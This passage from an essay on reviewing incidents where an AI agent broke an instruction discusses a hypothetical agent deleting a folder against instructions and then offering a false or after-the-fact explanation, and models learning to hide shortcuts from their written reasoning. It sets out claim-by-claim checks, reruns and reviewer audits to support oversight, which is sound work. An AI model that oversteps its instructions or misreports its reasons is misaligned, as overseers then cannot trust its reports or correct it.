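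The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first verdict, then read it and the reasons behind it, because the first reviewer may have noticed a command that the second missed. An exception is an appeal that claims a specific error by the first reviewer, such as a misread timestamp. In that case the second reviewer has to see the verdict before deciding, because the appeal is about it.

A different answer from a fresh reviewer doesn't prove that the first one was anchored. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate panels. The panels disagreed on 43 of them (25.9%), according to *The Review Lottery* (2026), and each panel rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two panels that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on about 38%. Judging an agent's action may be easier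 than judging research, but an organisation should find out how often its reviewers disagree on ordinary cases before it treats a reversal as strong evidence of anchoring.

Bringing in new reviewers also takes a lot of work, as ICLR found in 2026. During the discussion period, someone used a software flaw to publish the identities of many authors and reviewers, and some reviewers were then pressured to change their scores. ICLR considered starting again with new reviewers but decided that the workload would be unreasonable. The 18,054 existing reviewers had written 76,139 reviews. ICLR (2026) instead restored all scores to what they were before the rebuttals and gave each paper to a new area chair, the person who recommends whether to accept it. The new chairs read the original reviews and the discussion up to that point, and tried to infer how the discussion would have ended.

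The organisers reported that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is weak evidence, because the overall pattern could look normal even if many individual papers were wrongly accepted or rejected. The new chairs also saw the first scores, which made it harder for them to notice where the first reviewers had been too harsh.

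In reviews of AI agents, a fresh reviewer is worth using when the sanction is serious or the developer contests the verdict with new facts. The organisation should also send second reviewers some uncontested cases, without telling them which are which. If they overturn contested and uncontested verdicts equally often, the reversals probably reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers. If they almost never overturn anything, someone should check whether they are finding out the first verdict.

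## Checking that a change of mind was warranted

A reviewer who softens a verdict after hearing an agent's explanation may be correcting a mistake or making a new one, and the review form looks the same either way. If an agent says it deleted a folder because it held exposed passwords, and that is true, the softer verdict is probably fairer. But if the folder held holiday photographs, the reviewer's first verdict was right. Checking the change therefore means finding out whether the explanation was true and whether a false one would have persuaded the reviewer just as easily.

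Most experiments on wrong explanations use AI advice on questions such as car prices, news headlines and points of law. They can show how readily people accept a bad reason, but their participants weren't judging an action the AI had taken.

### Explanations that mainly increase agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI gave its verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right about exactly 75% of them. Half the participants also read a short explanation of the verdict.

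With explanations, people followed the AI's correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them. But the explanations did not detectably help people notice when the AI was wrong. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points, because this AI was usually right and about two-thirds of people's overrides were mistakes. The same explanations could lower accuracy if the AI were usually wrong. If we take both differences at face value, explanations add 4.7 correct answers for every 100 pieces of correct advice and remove 2.3 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice. They therefore help only if the AI is right more than about 33% of the time (2.3 / (4.7 + 2.3)). Agents that have broken a direct instruction may well have a good reason less often than that.

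Some participants saw two further verdicts, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. When these two agreed, people followed the AI more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. An agent's closing summary and its later answer to a reviewer may agree in the same way. Since both come from the same model, the answer does little to corroborate the summary.

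Mishra's participants saw the advice from the start, so the experiment didn't test late explanations. It also used short explanations of everyday judgements. A study of professional evaluators found a similar pattern with longer explanations. The evaluators deferred more to an AI when it gave a narrative rationale (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, as reported in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). In this field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

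Evaluators with an AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales increased compliance but led to no better decisions than the bare recommendations. The conference paper reports that both AI groups outperformed the evaluators who worked alone, but the later version that Wright quotes reports an improvement only with the bare recommendations. According to Wright, the rationales also led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have kept. The evaluators were giving up judgements that other experts shared, though the panel could also be wrong about which ideas would succeed.

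In the version that Wright quotes, the problem is that persuasive text replaces independent checking. Eye-tracking results in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offer some support, since explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. But the explanations did not significantly change how much of the AI's advice people accepted or how confident they were, so looking less at the plan didn't necessarily lead to a different decision.

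### False reasons and failed checks

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately misled participants, which none of the experiments above did. The 1,192 participants rated how true a statement was from 1 to 5, saw an AI call it true or false, and could then revise their rating, a design that suits the question of late explanations well. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason.

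A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points. Many of the explanations included specific details. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it by citing a national bus tour and a stop in Raleigh.

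Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false reasons may be more novel or emotional. But people whose first ratings were roughly right may also have had little room to move when an honest explanation confirmed them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a lie is more persuasive than an equally surprising truth.

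Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better protected. When the reason given would not have proved the verdict even if it were true, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less, with no clear difference for true headlines. A reviewer can likewise ask whether the agent's explanation, if true, would justify the deletion. But a well-constructed lie would pass that check, so the reviewer also has to check the facts.

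Checking can go wrong too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each answer, saw an answer from GPT-4, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final figure. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

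The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the AI was right, so the research was of some use, but they finished with about 74% of the questions right, roughly what they would have got by copying the AI. Judging by their notes, this may be because several of them found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation.

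Finding no evidence against an answer means little unless the search would probably have found some if the answer were wrong. Suppose a 20-minute search finds nothing against 90% of wrong answers and 98% of right ones. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should then be only about 77% confident.

Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by the same AI, to help them check its answer. The lists didn't improve accuracy. Where the AI's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would lead a non-expert toward the right one. An agent under review therefore shouldn't choose how the reviewer checks its explanation. But a reviewer who only has to look for a password file in a backup has a much easier task than someone researching surgery, and should be less prone to this kind of mistake.

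Wrong advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments in which people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. People working alone were right 27.5% of the time, and people with access to the AI were right 9.2% of the time. In the first experiment, those working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with the AI declined 6%.

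### A wrong score with the evidence beside it

Even people who have the relevant facts in front of them may correct a judgement too little. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers looked at a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair score, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the existing score and others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own score.

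When the original score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair score, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap between the two groups was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average. When the original score was too lenient, whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI made no clear difference.

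For reviews of agents, the size of the remaining error matters more than the label. The original score was three points off, and the teachers' own scores were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the group, although the list gave them the answer. The teachers received no explanation and had no earlier view of their own, so the result concerns the influence of somebody else's score. Still, if an organisation has an automated monitor score an agent's conduct before a person sees the case, and that score is unfairly harsh, the reviewer may leave much of the error in place, even with good evidence in the agent's favour on the same page.

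### Why an agent's account may omit the real cause

When a reviewer asks an agent why it deleted a folder, the agent's language model generates an answer from the question and whatever record of the session it still has. It has no separate record of the computation that produced the delete command. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such answers aren't really explanations, because they don't reflect the process behind the output. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that people also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, and that explaining a decision this way "is a different task" from making it.

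Sarkar's title is a stronger claim than a reviewer needs. An agent's later account can still be right, particularly if it matches reasons the agent wrote down before acting. Reasons written at the time are better evidence than later answers, but they can also be incomplete. For instance, if training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them.

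The agent in the running example might have deleted the folder because its clean-up step listed the folder as out of place. If asked for a reason afterwards, it might draw on a log that mentions a password file and say it deleted the folder because of the passwords. The facts in that answer would be true, but the passwords would not be why the agent deleted the folder. A reviewer who found the passwords in the backup would think the whole explanation had checked out.

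This is why facts about the world need to be treated separately from claims about the agent's motive. Much of the case for blaming the agent less depends on those claims.

### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer can deal with this by splitting the explanation into claims, checking each one, and changing the verdict only because of claims that hold up. Danry's team used an AI model to split explanations for their analysis, but an agent's answer is usually short enough to split by hand. In the fullest of the earlier justifications, for example, the agent claimed that anyone on the internet could read the passwords, that it put protecting them ahead of the instruction, and that the developer was not there to ask.

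| Claim | Where to check it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The folder held passwords | A backup made before the deletion | Without passwords, the justification fails |
| Anyone on the internet could read them | The folder's access settings at the time | Private passwords were in no immediate danger |
| The agent knew this before it acted | Log entries from before the delete command | It can't have acted on something it found out later |
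| It deleted the folder to protect them | Reruns with and without the passwords | Otherwise the benefit was a coincidence |
| It could not ask first or do something milder | The session record and the agent's permissions | Closing public access might have been enough |

The table puts the quickest and most decisive checks first. If the backup contains only photographs, the reviewer can stop there. Before each check, the reviewer should write down what result would count against the claim, such as "no password file in the backup". A search that could never produce such a result is not worth doing, so this step guards against the mistake Recchia's participants made.

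Each claim is then marked confirmed, refuted or unresolved. People in the film experiments could decline to answer but nearly stopped doing so once they had an AI's advice, so offering "unresolved" as an option isn't enough. The form should accept "confirmed" only with a pointer to a specific log entry or file, and treat every other claim as unresolved unless someone has refuted it.

Such pointers also make checking more likely. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. In one experiment it describes, checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, and people simply accepted the AI's answer. A reviewer who has to search a thousand log entries for one file access may do the same.

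Software can help find the entries. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts an agent's record into separate behaviours and links each one to the original messages, commands and results. The program uses fixed rules rather than a language model, which might invent something. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles the case of the deleted folder, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user may have wanted to keep. Sun and colleagues gave the sorted records to eight AI models and asked them to pick out decisions that a user ought to check. In most settings, the models did better with the sorted records than with the raw ones. But on records of real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, so a reviewer should use such a tool as an index to the log and still read the entries.

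### Testing the motive by rerunning the case

The log can show that the agent opened the password file before it deleted the folder, but not that it deleted the folder for that reason. Rerunning the case is the best available test. Canale and Soulis (2026) developed a careful version of this test in *ReplayRCA* to diagnose why agents fail at office tasks. They restore the agent's surroundings to their exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the agent continue five times. They also run a control that keeps the original action. Without it, they might credit the new action with a success that the agent would have had anyway on a second attempt.

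An investigator would test a motive by changing what the agent finds, as Anthropic did when it reran Claude Mythos 5 with edited evidence. For the deleted folder, the investigator could restore the project to the moment before the agent looked inside, then run the agent 20 times with the password file and 20 times with an ordinary text file in its place. If the agent deletes the folder in 17 of the first 20 runs and 2 of the second 20, the passwords very probably influenced the decision. If it deletes the folder in 17 and 16 runs, the passwords made little difference and the clean-up step is a more likely cause, though 20 runs of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate influence.

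Reruns also have to match the original closely. Canale and Soulis used a simulated online shop, where software could confirm that every replayed result was identical to the original. A real project may depend on outside services that have changed since the incident, and the model's supplier may have updated it. Even perfect reruns show only what the agent tends to do in that situation, so they are strong but indirect evidence about the original deletion. They also take time and money, so it is reasonable to leave the motive unresolved for minor incidents.

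### What the findings do to the verdict

Suppose the reviewer confirms that the folder held passwords, that the public could read them, and that the agent had opened the file before deleting anything. In the reruns, the agent deletes the folder 17 times with the passwords present and 16 times without them. The original deletion closed a real security hole, and this fact belongs in the incident report and may lower the damage estimate. But the reviewer has found no sign that the agent weighed security against the instruction. It would probably have deleted a harmless folder too, so "violation" should stand.

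Counts of 17 deletions and 2 give the reviewer good evidence for the motive, so the reviewer can turn to the last claim. If the agent had permission to close public access and didn't try, the deletion went further than it needed to, and the reviewer should soften the verdict without clearing the agent. If the agent had no milder option and no way to reach the developer, the case for "justified" is strong, provided the organisation lets agents put security ahead of an instruction.

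If the backup holds only photographs, the agent's explanation is false and gives no reason to soften the verdict. The false statement doesn't make the deletion itself worse, but it is evidence that the agent's reports are unreliable, and whoever decides how much to trust the agent in future should know about it.

One objection is that this procedure gives no credit to true explanations that nobody can check. By Bayes' rule, an unconfirmed claim can still deserve some weight. Ignoring such claims will sometimes be unfair, especially if they are unresolved only because the organisation kept no backup. But nobody knows how often agents' unconfirmed claims are true, so a reviewer who gives them some weight has to guess how much. A reasonable compromise is to leave the verdict unchanged, mark it as provisional, and avoid any permanent sanction that depends on an unresolved claim. Temporary limits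 on the agent's permissions can stay in place.

### Comparing revisions after sound and unsound explanations

A supervisor can use the same checks to find out whether reviewers are changing their minds for good reasons. The supervisor takes cases in which a reviewer recorded "violation" and then read the agent's explanation, and has somebody else check the explanations fully. An explanation counts as sound if its claims prove true and justify a milder verdict. The supervisor then compares how often each reviewer softened the verdict after sound explanations and after unsound ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

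| Reviewer (invented numbers) | Softened after sound explanations | Softened after unsound explanations | Softened overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 54% |
| B | 24 of 40 (60%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 30% |
| C | 4 of 40 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 7% |

The overall revision rate is misleading. Reviewer A looks the most open-minded but softens verdicts almost as often after bad explanations as after good ones. Reviewer B revises less often but accepts as many good explanations as A and rejects most of the bad ones. Reviewer C seldom changes a verdict, which avoids nearly all the wrong revisions but leaves 36 overly harsh verdicts in place.

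The gap between the first two rates measures how well a reviewer tells good explanations from bad. It is 10 points for A, 50 for B and 5 for C. For comparison, the people predicting student dropouts in Spillner and colleagues' experiment had a gap of 14 points. With this many cases, the margin of error on A's gap is about 20 points either way, so A may be somewhat better than the table shows or may not be telling good explanations from bad at all. B's gap is too large to be due to chance.

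A and C need different help. For A, the supervisor could require a log entry or file to support every claim that changes a verdict. C may be closed-minded or may believe the rules don't allow reasons to count, so the supervisor should first ask how C understands the rules. Telling both to be more open to explanations could improve C's record but would probably make A's worse.

The comparison has to include cases in which the reviewer kept the first verdict. A supervisor who checks only the revised cases will miss C's 36 overly harsh verdicts. The person who sorts the explanations also shouldn't know what the reviewer decided, because knowing that a respected colleague revised a verdict could make a weak explanation look sound.

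Sorting explanations can go wrong even in careful research. The trivia examples in the paper by Danry and colleagues list the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item, but it would be unfair to mark a reviewer down for believing that explanation. Having two people sort the explanations independently, and setting aside any they disagree on, would catch some of these errors.
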